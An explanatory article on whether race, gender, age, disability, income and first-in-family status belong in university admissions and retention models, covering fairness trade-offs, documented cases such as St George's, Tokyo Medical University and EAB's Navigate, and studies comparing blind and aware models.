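# Protected attributes and family background in university admissions and retention models

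## What are these models, and which personal attributes can go into them?

An *admissions model* is any model or formula that a university uses to score or rank applicants. A *retention model* predicts whether an enrolled student will leave, fail or graduate; colleges and software companies often call it an early warning system. Both rely mainly on academic records, such as school grades, test scores and credits earned. They can also use personal attributes, such as age, race, gender, disability, household income, and whether the student's parents completed a degree.

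Researchers disagree about whether those facts belong in a model. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, by Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, reviews the arguments about models that predict who will drop out of school or college. Some researchers argue that demographic data make predictions more accurate, or that leaving them out hides real inequality between groups. Others, including Baker and colleagues, want developers to keep such data out of the predictions and use them afterwards to check that the model works equally well for every group.

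### From past records to a decision

Building a retention model starts with choosing an *outcome*, the event to predict, such as a student's failure to register for the second year. Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, trained models on a national US dataset to predict whether students who had ever attended a four-year university earned a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. The event that is easiest to count may not be the one the college cares about. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, a study using records from a public college in Ontario, repeat a warning from earlier critics that the likelihood of dropping out is an unreliable guide to who needs help.

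A model's *features* are the pieces of information about a person that it takes as input. Gándara and Anahideh used native language, family composition and parental education, along with test scores, first-year grades, credits earned and a few facts about the student's high school. Some universities also use data from student ID card swipes.

Software then fits the model to the records of past students, whose outcomes the university already knows. In logistic regression, a simple and common design, it searches for the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. The result is an equation:

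log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the student leaves, each x is a feature and each b is the weight on that feature. Adding an attribute to the model adds one term. Suppose x is 1 for a *first-in-family* student, meaning one whose parents did not complete a degree, and 0 for everyone else, and its weight is 0.4. If two students have identical grades and credits but only one is first-in-family, that student's predicted risk of leaving is 27% when the other's is 20%, or 60% when the other's is 50%. More elaborate methods can give the attribute a large effect for some students and almost none for others.

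Developers usually test the fitted model on past students whose data they didn't use to fit it. The model can then give each new student a *score*, here a predicted risk between 0 and 1. The university sets a *threshold*, and every student whose score is above it gets a *flag*, the label "at risk". The threshold often depends on how many students the advisers have time to see.

The last step is the decision, usually made by someone who never sees the equation. McConvey and colleagues describe an adviser who, in the first weeks of term, has a list of forty flagged students and will spend the next month arranging meetings, tutoring and financial aid counselling for them. Her college bought the system from a vendor, which chose the features and the outcome to predict. Contracts for such systems generally forbid the college to inspect or change the model.

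Many admissions models are formulas whose weights are set by hand rather than fitted to data. An admissions office or a state system decides, for example, how many points to give for grades and how many for test scores. If a university does fit its model to past data, it knows how admitted students did but can only guess how rejected applicants would have done, a problem that retention models largely avoid.

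### What a high risk score does to a student

A university can use a prediction to rank applicants, to decide who gets support, or to forecast who will leave. The same calculation can have different consequences for the student in each case. An applicant rated as likely to fail may lose a place, while an enrolled student with the same rating may gain an adviser, a tutor or a grant. If the university only uses the forecast to budget for next year's student numbers, individual scores may never affect anyone.

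The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how a university uses the model. Gándara and Anahideh point out that if a model wrongly predicts failure for Black and Hispanic students, an admissions office using it would shut some of them out. A university using the same model to target support would send help to students who did not need it and overlook white and Asian students who were closer to failing. Pessimistic predictions could also steer students away from advanced work if a university uses them to recommend courses or majors.

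Support can also have drawbacks. McConvey and colleagues describe two invented students, based on patterns at the Ontario college. One is nineteen and the first in her family to attend college. The model flags her largely because of her postal code, her funding source and her family's education, though she is managing well, and she takes the flag as a judgment that she does not belong. The other is an international student who is struggling in his third language. Because past international students completed their studies at high rates, the model rates him as low risk, and his adviser does not learn that he exists until he fails to register for the winter term.

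### How many universities use them

Simple formulas are common in US admissions, while software that reads or scores applications is rare. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey by the College Board, which runs the SAT. The survey went to about 2,800 institutions, and more than 300 four-year colleges answered. Of these, 38% put at least some applicants through an institutional formula, and 35% guaranteed admission to at least some who met criteria set by a state or university system. By comparison, 88% used holistic review, in which staff weigh academic and personal qualities together, and many colleges mix these methods. The colleges that use formulas are mostly large public universities. Among large public universities with admit rates of 40% or more, 67% used one, compared with 14% of highly selective colleges.

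Bloem and colleagues found that 5% of colleges used artificial intelligence to sort or process applications and 1% used it to score written materials automatically. Thirteen percent used it for statistical enrollment analytics, and half were considering doing so.

Prediction is more common once students have enrolled. *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) reports the results of a survey that the news outlet Inside Higher Ed ran with the firm Hanover Research in March and April 2026. Of the US technology chiefs who answered, 55% said their institution used predictive analytics for enrollment and retention, and 54% said it used them to identify at-risk students early. Only 17% said their institution used none for student success. The survey's 72% figure for early alert and intervention systems is a looser measure of prediction, because a lecturer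 can raise an alert by hand without a model. Only 130 of the 2,379 invited officers responded, and technology companies advertise in the report, so the true shares could differ noticeably from these.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. EDUCAUSE (2024), an association for technology in higher education, asked about "AI tools" and got a much lower figure. Among respondents whose institutions analyse student success, 22% said they used such tools for it. A college running an ordinary logistic regression might well answer yes to "predictive analytics" and no to "AI". A three-day EDUCAUSE (2024) poll, which had 103 responses and which a software vendor helped to design, found that 33% of institutions used predictive analytics for student enrollment, more than for any other area.

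Comparable percentages for Europe are hard to find. The European University Association (EUA) reports that few institutions there have the large datasets needed to label students "at risk", and that leaders and students in many places worry about privacy and bias in collecting them.

### The six attributes

A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The list differs by country, but most include age, race, gender and disability. They usually leave out *family background*, meaning household income and parental education.

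| Attribute | How a university usually learns it | Does discrimination law commonly protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Date of birth on the application | Yes, often with wide exceptions |
| Race | The student's answer to an optional question | Yes |
| Gender | The application form or identity documents | Yes |
| Disability | The student's own disclosure, often to a support office after enrolling | Yes |
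| Household income | Financial aid forms | Rarely |
| First-in-family status | A question about the parents' education | Rarely |

The gaps in these records vary widely by attribute. Nearly every file contains a date of birth. Students can choose not to report their race, and universities in some European countries, including France, generally do not ask. US colleges generally may not ask about disability before admission, and students who never disclose a disability are indistinguishable in the data from students without one. Income is often missing for students who did not apply for aid, so analysts use substitutes. In US schools, the usual substitute is eligibility for free or reduced-price meals, which Baker and colleagues call an imperfect proxy for poverty. Students self-report first-in-family status, and institutions define it differently.

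A university cannot change most of these attributes. Baker and colleagues come close to defining demographic data this way, since a school can work on a pupil's attendance but cannot feasibly house a homeless pupil. An adviser learns little about what to do next from a flag based mainly on such features. Schools partly control some attributes, however. A school cannot change the language a family speaks at home, but it teaches English so that pupils will stop being classified as English learners. A pupil may also be older than their classmates because the school made them repeat a year.

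### Leaving an attribute out, or putting it in

Developers train a *blind model* without the protected attributes under study and an *aware model* with them. Computer scientists sometimes call the blind approach "fairness through unawareness". Baker and colleagues also describe an intermediate approach, still uncommon in education, in which developers use the attribute during training to even out errors between groups, for instance by giving more weight to mistakes about one group's students.

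A blind model can still use a good deal of information about the missing attribute through a *proxy*, a permitted feature correlated with it. A postcode can be a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Gándara and Anahideh list socioeconomic status and school district as other features that correlate with race and can reintroduce historical racial patterns into the predictions.

In US law, an aware model that gives race its own weight is open to a complaint of *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. This is close to what European law calls direct discrimination. A blind model full of proxies is open to a complaint of *disparate impact*, which means that a neutral rule burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. This is close to indirect discrimination in Europe. Statisticians use "disparate impact"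 more loosely, for any policy that unintentionally burdens one group more than another.

### Calibration, missed cases and false alarms

One test of whether a retention model treats two groups of students equally well is *calibration*, which requires students with the same risk score to leave at the same rate in both groups. If the model gives some students a risk of 0.6, about 60% of those students in each group should leave. Without calibration, the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, and an adviser who knew this would have reason to read the scores differently by group.

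A second test looks at errors. A *missed case* is a student who leaves without having had a flag. A *false alarm* is a flag on a student who stays. The missed-case rate is a share of all leavers and the false-alarm rate is a share of all stayers; the test asks for both to be equal across groups. (The research literature says "false negative" and "false positive", but the meanings flip with the outcome. McConvey and colleagues predict success, so their false positive is a struggling student whom nobody contacts. In a model that predicts leaving, a false positive is a student who was fine.)

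There is also *statistical parity*, which asks only that the model flag the same share of each group.

These tests can conflict even when the model has no defect. For example, suppose a model gives each student in two groups of 100 a score of either 0.6, which leads to a flag, or 0.2, which does not. In both groups, exactly 60% of the students who score 0.6 and 20% of those who score 0.2 have the predicted outcome. The groups differ only in how many students receive each score.

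| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students scoring 0.6 (flagged) | 25 | 75 |
| … of whom leave | 15 | 45 |
| Students scoring 0.2 (not flagged) | 75 | 25 |
| … of whom leave | 15 | 5 |
| All leavers | 30 | 50 |
| Missed cases, as a share of leavers | 50% | 10% |
| False alarms, as a share of stayers | 14% | 60% |

The model passes the calibration test perfectly but fails the error test badly. It fails to flag half of the students who leave in group A, but only a tenth of those in group B. It wrongly flags 10 of the 70 students who stay in group A and 30 of the 50 in group B. The gap comes from the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurs in a group (30% in A and 50% in B). Four in ten students with a score of 0.6 will stay, so a group with many such students gets many false alarms. Fewer students stay in that group, so the false alarms affect a larger share of them.

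Adjusting the flags does not solve the problem. The university could lower group B's false-alarm rate to 14% by flagging only about 18 of the group's 75 high scorers, but it would then miss 79% of the group's leavers. Unflagged students in the two groups would also no longer be equally likely to leave, since about 48% would leave in group B, against 20% in group A.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the problem is general, with an equation that ties the quantities together:

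false-alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) / V] × (1 − missed-case rate)

Here p is the base rate and V is the share of flagged students who leave. In the example, V is 0.6 for both groups, so the equation gives 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.5, or 14%, for group A and 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%, for group B. If V is equal across groups and p is not, the two error rates cannot both be equal across groups unless the flag is never wrong or nobody receives it. Chouldechova calls equal V *predictive parity*. It follows from calibration when there are only two scores, but may not with a longer scale, because students above the threshold can score mostly just above it in one group and far above it in the other.

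A closely related theorem applies to the scores themselves, without a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal: the scores are calibrated within each group, leavers have the same average score in both groups, and so do stayers. In the example, leavers average 0.40 in group A and 0.56 in group B, and stayers average 0.26 and 0.44. The three conditions can hold approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

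Both papers address a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Defenders of the score replied that it was equally well calibrated for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, an imperfect score could not meet both standards.

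The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to both blind and aware models, whether people or software assign the risk scores. In their setup, the scoring rule uses a person's features but not their group, though the features may reveal it. Adding race to a retention model or removing it therefore can't resolve the conflict while base rates differ. It can only change how accurate the model is and which students bear the errors.

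Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up, and for universities the answer may depend on how they use the model. If applicants are rejected because of the 0.6 in the example, the worst harm falls on the 30 people in group B who would have stayed. If the 0.6 leads to a call from an adviser instead, those 30 may lose an hour and feel some embarrassment, and the 15 students in group A who leave without getting a call have the stronger complaint.

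## How have universities used these attributes in scoring systems?

Few universities publish the formulas they use to score people. Most public knowledge of these formulas comes from whistleblowers, official inquiries and journalists' requests for records, so the known cases are skewed toward systems that people had reason to complain about.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s St George's, a medical school in London, received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. Choosing whom to interview took a lot of staff time, and selectors were not always consistent. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to make these choices. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how Franglen studied the selectors' choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its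 scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selectors' gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview than white men with the same academic record. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, found that having a non-European name worsened an applicant's score by about 15 points, and that being a woman worsened it by three points on average.

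According to the editorial, as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. St George's offered places to about 70% of the people it interviewed. If those 60 had been interviewed and received offers at the same rate, about 42 of them would have received an offer each year.

Two senior lecturers at the school, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, reported the program to the Commission in December 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls vilification by colleagues and warnings that the school would now fill up with weak students from ethnic minorities. The Commission found that St George's had practised racial and sexual discrimination but decided not to serve a formal notice on the school. St George's cooperated with the inquiry, tried to trace the people it might have harmed, and offered places to three applicants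 it had turned down.

The Commission also criticised the staff who relied on the program. Many did not know what it contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. The Commission recommended adding a question about race to the national application form. Without that question, nobody could compare the share of minority students among applicants with the share among those admitted.

The editorial argues that the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected the selectors' existing practice. The high correlation only partly supports this, because a correlation across all applicants can hide a difference in how the program treated a small group. There is other evidence that the problem was wider than one program. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, which the editorial treated as a reason to worry about the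 other schools. Automation still made a difference, because a lenient selector might once have let some of these applicants through, whereas after 1982 every one of them faced the same deduction.

### Tokyo Medical University

The penalties at St George's came from copying selectors' habits, but administrators at Tokyo Medical University chose the score adjustments themselves and kept them secret. The scheme came to light in 2018, after prosecutors alleged that the university had admitted an education ministry official's son as part of a bribe. Lawyers whom the university hired to investigate reported that August that staff had also been altering the marks of whole groups of applicants for more than a decade.

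The alteration in the 2018 entrance exam applied to an essay marked out of 100. Staff first multiplied everyone's mark by 0.8, and then gave some applicants a bonus:

adjusted mark = 0.8 × essay mark + bonus

Men on their first, second or third attempt at the exam got 20 points, and men on their fourth got 10. Men who had already failed four or more times got none, as did all women. A woman who wrote a perfect essay received 80 points, the same as a first-time male applicant whose essay had earned 75. If both had earned 70, the woman's adjusted mark was 56 and the man's was 76.

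The university wanted to limit the number of women because administrators believed that women would leave medicine or work shorter hours after having children. It marked down repeat applicants because it believed they were less likely to pass the national licensing exam. Applicants on later attempts are usually older, so the number of attempts also worked as a proxy for age.

In November 2018 the university acknowledged that it had wrongly rejected 101 applicants over two years, most of them women, and offered to admit some of them. An education ministry inquiry then found improper practices at several other medical schools. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered the university to pay damages to 27 women.

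### GRADE at the University of Texas at Austin

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin built a model called GRADE to help staff review applications to its doctoral programme. Its developers fitted a logistic regression to the department's past admissions decisions, using applicants' grades, test scores, previous universities and letters of recommendation. The model predicted whether the admissions committee would have admitted an applicant, not whether the applicant would do well in the programme. The university has a separate dashboard for predicting whether undergraduates will graduate.

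According to *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024), the department had too many applications for a traditional review, so it asked reviewers to "validate" the applicants with very high or very low scores and to spend most of their time on those for whom the model's prediction was uncertain. A person still looked at every file, but an applicant with a low score had to change the mind of a reviewer who was only checking that score.

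Critics argued that a model fitted to past decisions would repeat any unfairness in them. A degree from a prestigious university or a letter full of praise for an applicant's research depends partly on opportunities the applicant had years earlier, and a model trained on the decisions of a committee that had always favoured such applicants would favour them too. Reviewers' agreement with the scores could not show that the scores were fair, because the model had been trained to reproduce reviewers' decisions.

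The department stopped using GRADE in 2020. Lee and colleagues attribute this to widespread concern that GRADE was reinforcing historical biases, but the department said the software had become difficult to maintain. The critics based their case on the model's design. This is weaker evidence of harm than the St George's inquiry, which identified the penalties and estimated how many people they affected.

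### Race in EAB's Navigate

The best-documented retention model is Navigate, advising software sold by EAB, a US education company. More than 500 universities were using it by 2021. EAB fits a separate model to each university's own records. EAB's *Understanding the Risk Score* (2018), a guide for its customers, says the models use ten years of student data and more than 40 features, including demographic ones.

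Advisers saw much less than this. For each student, the software displayed a risk level and a short list of "influencers" meant to explain it. EAB's staff chose the influencers that advisers were most likely to be able to act on, such as grades or the share of attempted credits the student had earned. The guide lists eight, none of them demographic, so an adviser could read the explanation of a score without learning that race had contributed to it.

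Todd Feathers, a reporter at the US news organisation The Markup, used public records laws to ask the University of Massachusetts Amherst for the number of students at each risk level, broken down by race, gender, major and grades (Feathers, 2020, *UMass EAB data request*). Feathers also asked for EAB's reports on how the model worked. The university sent the numbers but withheld the reports because EAB asked it to treat them as trade secrets.

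EAB's report for another customer, the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, did become public. EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020) describes a set of logistic regressions that predict whether a student will return for the next term. Each covers students at a different stage, and the role of the personal attributes changes from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Race | Gender | First-in-family status | Age at first term |
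|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before enrolment | High impact | Minor | Minor | Not used |
| First day | High impact | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| 1–60 credits | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| 61–120 credits | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| More than 120 credits | Minor | Minor | Minor | High impact |

Household income and disability do not appear at any stage. A "high impact" feature accounts for more than 5% of the variation in scores among students at a given stage. It could shift many students' scores moderately or a few students' scores a lot. The report omits the weights and whether belonging to a particular racial group raised or lowered a student's score. Race has its greatest influence before students have any college grades, when an adviser meeting a new student also has the least other information.

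The report strongly supports using some kind of model. If the university could contact a quarter of its students, a list based on EAB's model would include 47% of those about to leave, compared with 35% for a list based on college grades alone and 25% for a random list. But these figures can't show whether race improved the predictions, because EAB compared its full model, which had more than 20 features at most stages, with a model that used only grades, and did not report how well the full model would do without race. EAB also tested accuracy separately for transfer students and for students with different grades and numbers of credits, but the report has no such test by race.

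### What The Markup found, and what followed

The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) names four universities where the software rated Black students as high-risk at two to four times the rate of white students: Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin–Milwaukee, Houston and Texas A&M. *Schools keep using algorithms they don't understand* (2021), a blog post that quotes the investigation, gives the figures for one university, where Black women were 2.8 times as likely as white women to be labeled high-risk, and Black men were 3.9 times as likely as white men.

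These ratios compare how often each group received the label, not how often the label was wrong. Different base rates could produce such a gap even in a calibrated model that did not use race. Checking whether they did would require data on each group's later outcomes, which the published figures do not include. The ratios also do not separate the part of the gap that came from including race as a feature from the part that came from grades, credits and other features.

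The more serious concern was how advisers might use the label. A function called Major Explorer showed them how a student's risk would fall if the student switched to a "less risky" subject. Experts told The Markup that this would encourage advisers to steer Black students out of science, mathematics and engineering. The investigation did not measure how many students changed subject as a result, so this remained a prediction. Faculty and advisers said they had rarely, if ever, been trained to interpret the scores.

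EAB replied that each university decides which variables go into its model. Ed Venit, an executive at the company, said it offered race as an option to highlight disparities and "prod schools to take action to break the pattern". The Milwaukee report supports part of this defence, since it showed the university in August 2020, months before the investigation came out, that race was a high-impact predictor. Yet representatives of Milwaukee, Texas A&M and Massachusetts Amherst said they did not know exactly how the algorithm weighed race, and some administrators at Texas A&M had not known that it used race at all. The argument about highlighting disparities is harder to accept, because a university can count how many students of each race receive each risk label, as Feathers did, without making race an input, and an adviser looking at one student's score sees no disparity.

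The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* reports that Texas A&M, the first university to respond, said it would remove the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for new models without race. The University of Massachusetts Amherst appeared to have hidden the scores from some users but would not confirm it, and the University of Houston changed nothing. EAB said its customers disagreed about the value of demographic data and that it was reviewing the matter with them.

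### What Navigate does with race now

EAB has renamed the score. *Using Navigate Analytics to Inform Data-Driven Planning* (2022), an EAB presentation for customers, describes how the software translates each student's predictive score into a "predicted support level" of low, medium or high. The new name draws attention to what the university needs to do rather than to a defect in the student, but the underlying score is still a prediction from past students' records.

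EAB leaves the choice of features to each customer, so whether Navigate uses race depends on the university. Demographic features remained in the product after 2021. Washburn University's *FAQ's and Resources* (2023), a guide for staff at a public university in Kansas, lists "demographic information" among more than 20 data points behind the support level, but does not specify which attributes this includes. Students at Washburn cannot see their own level. In undated advice on building equitable models, EAB recommends that students at least be able to ask about a model that affects them, and says it gives every university a report listing the variables in that university's model.

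Differences between racial groups also remain in at least one recent set of results. University of Central Florida's *Florida Sunshine Law Request* (2024) gives the support levels of nearly 57,000 undergraduates in spring 2024. Here are the shares of students with a "high" level, leaving out those with no level:

| Group | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 69% | 59% |
| White | 43% | 59% | 51% |

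A Black student at Central Florida was about 1.2 times as likely as a white student to have a "high" level, and the gap between men and women was larger. The university's document does not say whether race or gender was a feature in the model.

The ratio of 1.2 does not show an improvement over the ratios of two to four in The Markup's investigation. Half of white students were at the "high" level, so the ratio could not have exceeded two even if every Black student had been there. The level is so common because the model predicts a demanding outcome, graduating in the student's current major within four years, or three for transfer students. Even among students with a grade average of 3.0 or better, 43% had a "high" level. A ratio between groups depends heavily on where a university sets its threshold, so comparisons between universities that ignore their thresholds can be badly misleading.

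### A national statistic built from personal characteristics

England's Office for Students, which regulates universities, uses personal attributes more openly than EAB and for a different purpose. Its "associations between characteristics of students" (ABCS) measure is an official statistic that estimates how likely people with a given combination of characteristics are to enter higher education, or to continue and do well once enrolled. The characteristics vary with the outcome. They include ethnicity, sex and measures of disadvantage, such as eligibility for free school meals and how deprived the home area is. For enrolled students, they also include age and disability.

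Statisticians fit a regression to national records and sort people into five bands by the predicted rate of going to university for their combination of characteristics. They combine characteristics to find gaps that each one alone would hide. White boys from poor areas, for example, are unusually unlikely to go to university, but this is hard to see from the separate rates for white pupils, boys and pupils from poor areas because each of those groups is very large. Universities can use the bands to set targets in the equal access plans they submit to the regulator.

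An ABCS model puts everyone with the same combination of characteristics in the same band, whatever their grades or plans. This suits a statistic about groups, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to admit or advise a particular student, and the Office for Students did not design it for that. Removing the attributes would leave nothing to measure, because they are the whole subject of the analysis.

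### Attributes entered by design and bias learned from past decisions

Designers of a scoring system decide separately whether to include an attribute and where its weight comes from. In Tokyo, administrators put sex and repeat attempts into the formula and chose the weight of each. A rule like that is easy to find once someone obtains the formula, and easy to delete. Such rules can also be public, as in countries whose published admissions rules list extra points for characteristics such as age or gender.

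At St George's, someone had to decide that the program would infer race from names and birthplaces, but the selectors' earlier choices determined the size of the penalty. Deleting the names would have removed the direct penalty, but the program could still have copied the selectors' bias in other ways, for example if they had also undervalued the schools that minority applicants tended to attend. GRADE also predicted a committee's decisions, and such a model can reproduce the committee's prejudices whether or not race is among its features. The remedy is to predict something else, such as how students perform after admission.

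Navigate's weights are based on earlier students' outcomes, such as whether they returned or graduated, rather than on a selector's opinion of them. That is an advantage, but the university also influences those outcomes. If it gave Black students poor advice or too little financial aid for ten years, more of them will have left, and the model will assign a higher risk to the next Black student who enrols. In its advice on equitable models, EAB itself warns that an unexamined model might treat past outcomes as benchmarks to reproduce.

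Texas A&M asked for a model that did not use race, but this did not change the historical data the model learned from. Iris Palmer, who studies these systems at the think tank New America, told The Markup that removing race would not necessarily improve matters, because other features can act as proxies for it.

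## Do retention models predict better, or more fairly, when given these attributes?

EAB's Milwaukee report compared the company's full model with one that used only college grades, so it didn't show how much race itself contributed. Several research teams have fitted the same model with and without protected attributes, using other institutions' records. The attributes rarely made the predictions noticeably more accurate. They usually had little effect on fairness either, and whether they improved or worsened it depended on what the model predicted and how the researchers defined fairness.

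### Blind and aware models at one large university

*Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) used records of 93,457 residential students and 24,198 students in fully online degrees at one of the largest public universities in the United States, which admits 86% of its applicants. The models predicted at the end of a student's first term whether the student would return the following autumn. The 58 features included school grades, admissions test scores, major and first-term course results.

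The aware model used four attributes that the blind model left out: gender, first-in-family status, high financial need and underrepresented minority status, which covered anyone who was neither Asian nor white. Yu and colleagues fitted both models to earlier entrants and tested them on the 14,275 residential and 6,939 online students who started in autumn 2018, much as a university would apply a model to a new class.

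| | Residential, blind | Residential, aware | Online, blind | Online, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 83.9% | 83.9% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Leavers flagged | 54.1% | 54.1% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Stayers not flagged | 89.1% | 89.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

These results come from gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. None of the differences between blind and aware models is statistically significant. The online gain in accuracy means that about 14 more students out of 6,939 were classified correctly, and with logistic regression the blind model did slightly better.

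Accuracy is a limited measure here because most students stayed. The residential figures imply that about 15% of the tested students left, so a rule that flagged nobody would have been right about 85% of the time. That rule would be more accurate than both models but useless to an adviser. The share of leavers flagged is more informative, and adding the attributes did not improve that either. Both residential models missed almost half of the students who left.

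Yu and colleagues kept age in both versions of their model, including the "blind" one. They mention age among legally protected characteristics, but grouped it with school grades and test scores as something students bring with them. Their study therefore shows the effect of removing four other attributes while keeping age. This matters most for the online programmes, where the average student was 27.

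Yu and colleagues tested two explanations for the small effect. The first was that the attributes carry little information about who leaves. To test it, they predicted leaving from the four attributes alone, in every combination, and measured the fit with an adjusted McFadden R², which is near 0 when the features do not help and would be 1 if they predicted perfectly. The R² was 0.006 for both residential and online students. Some groups left more often than others, but only by a few percentage points, and most of the variation was between students in the same group.

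Alternatively, the blind model's features might already reveal the attributes. Yu and colleagues tried to predict each attribute from those features and concluded that only gender was plausibly encoded in them, with values of 0.159 for online students and 0.187 for residential students. The first explanation therefore accounts for more of the result at this university. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attributes might contribute more at a university with larger gaps between groups.

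### Small movements in the risk ranking

Two equally accurate models can put different students at the top of an adviser's list. Yu and colleagues ranked the tested students by predicted risk under both models and compared each student's place. In the table below, a positive number means the aware model moved the group towards the high-risk end.

| Group | Residential: share who left | Residential: average move | Online: share who left | Online: average move |
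|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in-family | 17.9% | −62 | 43.7% | +19 |
| Not first-in-family | 13.5% | +27 | 44.1% | −14 |
| Underrepresented minority | 16.8% | −23 | 46.6% | −1 |
| White or Asian | 13.7% | +13 | 42.4% | +1 |
| High financial need | 17.0% | −7 | 45.8% | −60 |
| Lower financial need | 12.8% | +7 | 40.5% | +105 |
| Men | 15.6% | −15 | 49.5% | −88 |
| Women | 14.0% | +16 | 40.7% | +51 |

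In every pair, the group that left more often moved down the risk ranking when the model was given the attributes. The blind model had already raised first-in-family students' predicted risk for low grades and part-time study. The aware model probably ranked residential first-in-family students lower because they left slightly less often than other students with similar records.

The shifts in rank are small. The widest gap, between online students with high and lower financial need, is about 165 places in a list of 6,939. The gap for residential first-in-family students is 89 places out of 14,275, or 0.6% of the list. Yu and colleagues found no significant change in who was flagged or in how error rates differed between groups. For residential students, both models' error rates differed between groups on all four attributes, especially in the share of leavers they flagged.

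Yu and colleagues nevertheless recommend including the attributes, because the slight shift narrowed the gaps in predicted risk between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. That is a modest basis for a general recommendation, since the shift was found at one university and was too small to change the flags. The recommendation also depends on the assumption that a lower risk ranking is good for a student.

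### Virginia's community colleges

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, assume the opposite, that students benefit from being flagged because colleges use flags to offer advising and tutoring. They built two logistic regressions from the records of Virginia's community college system. One uses about 5.2 million course enrolments to predict whether a student will finish a course with at least a C. The other uses data on about 386,000 students to predict whether a student will complete a degree or certificate within six years. Each has nearly 300 features, and the basic versions leave out race.

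Both models predict success, so a college would flag the students with the lowest scores. If it flagged the lowest 30% in the course model, the flagged group would include white students of whom 53.8% completed the course and Black students of whom 47.2% did. The race-blind model overestimated Black students' chances of success and underestimated white students' chances. The college would therefore miss some Black students just above the cutoff who were at higher risk than some of the white students it flagged.

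A gap in average success below a cutoff does not by itself show that a model is miscalibrated, because Black students' average would be lower even in a well-calibrated model if their scores were concentrated nearer the bottom of the range. But Bird and colleagues also compared students within narrow bands of scores, and in the course model white students did better in nearly every band. The evidence of miscalibration is weaker for the degree model. Among students in the lowest 30% of scores, 4.1% of white students and 3.4% of Black students completed their degrees, and the two groups' results were closer within the lower bands, so averaging may account for more of the gap.

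To estimate how many students this affects, Bird and colleagues simulated a fairer list by swapping the highest-scoring flagged white students for the lowest-scoring unflagged Black students until both flagged groups had the same success rate. If the college flagged the lowest-scoring tenth of students in the course model, the swaps would increase the number of flagged Black students by 23%, from 14.1% to 17.3% of all Black students. The method relies on the same averages as the 30% comparison and may overstate the number. A college could not use it on current students because it requires knowing who eventually succeeded.

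The journal version, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025), keeps the main conclusion that either model would direct too little support to Black students near the cutoff, but it revises some estimates. The degree model's bias is now more than five times as large when a college flags the lowest tenth of students as when it flags the lowest half, up from nearly four times in the working paper. The course model's bias was roughly the same at every cutoff in the working paper, but in the journal version it is larger at the lowest half than at the lowest tenth. The success rates above and the race weights below come from the working paper and are best treated as approximate.

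### Why adding race helped one model and not the other

Bird and colleagues found that adding race to the course model shrank the calibration gap, especially among the students at highest risk, but adding it to the degree model widened the gap slightly. The two models drew on the same colleges and many of the same kinds of features, so the difference is a reason not to generalize about how adding race affects calibration.

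Most of the difference comes from the weights. In the course model, the weight on being Black was −0.3. In a logistic regression, that multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.3), or 0.74. If a student in the comparison group has a predicted 50% chance of completing the course, a Black student with the same record has a predicted 43% chance, which is enough of a difference to move students across a cutoff. Black students were less likely to pass than their administrative records suggested because of something missing from those records, and race served as a rough stand-in for it.

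In the degree model, the weight for Black students was −0.03, which lowers a predicted 50% to 49%, and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Race added almost no information beyond the other features, so including it could barely improve how the model ranked students. A single weight also shifts every Black student's log-odds by the same amount, so it cannot correct a gap that, as in this model, is wide among the riskiest tenth of students and narrow elsewhere.

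Bird and colleagues also fitted separate models for Black and white students, so that each feature could have a different weight in each group. This reduced the bias in the course model but made it much worse in the degree model at most cutoffs. One reason is that a separate model ranks Black students only against one another, so exactly a tenth of them fall into the lowest tenth. In the shared degree model, well over a tenth did. Equalising the flag rates therefore removed flags from Black students who were unlikely to finish.

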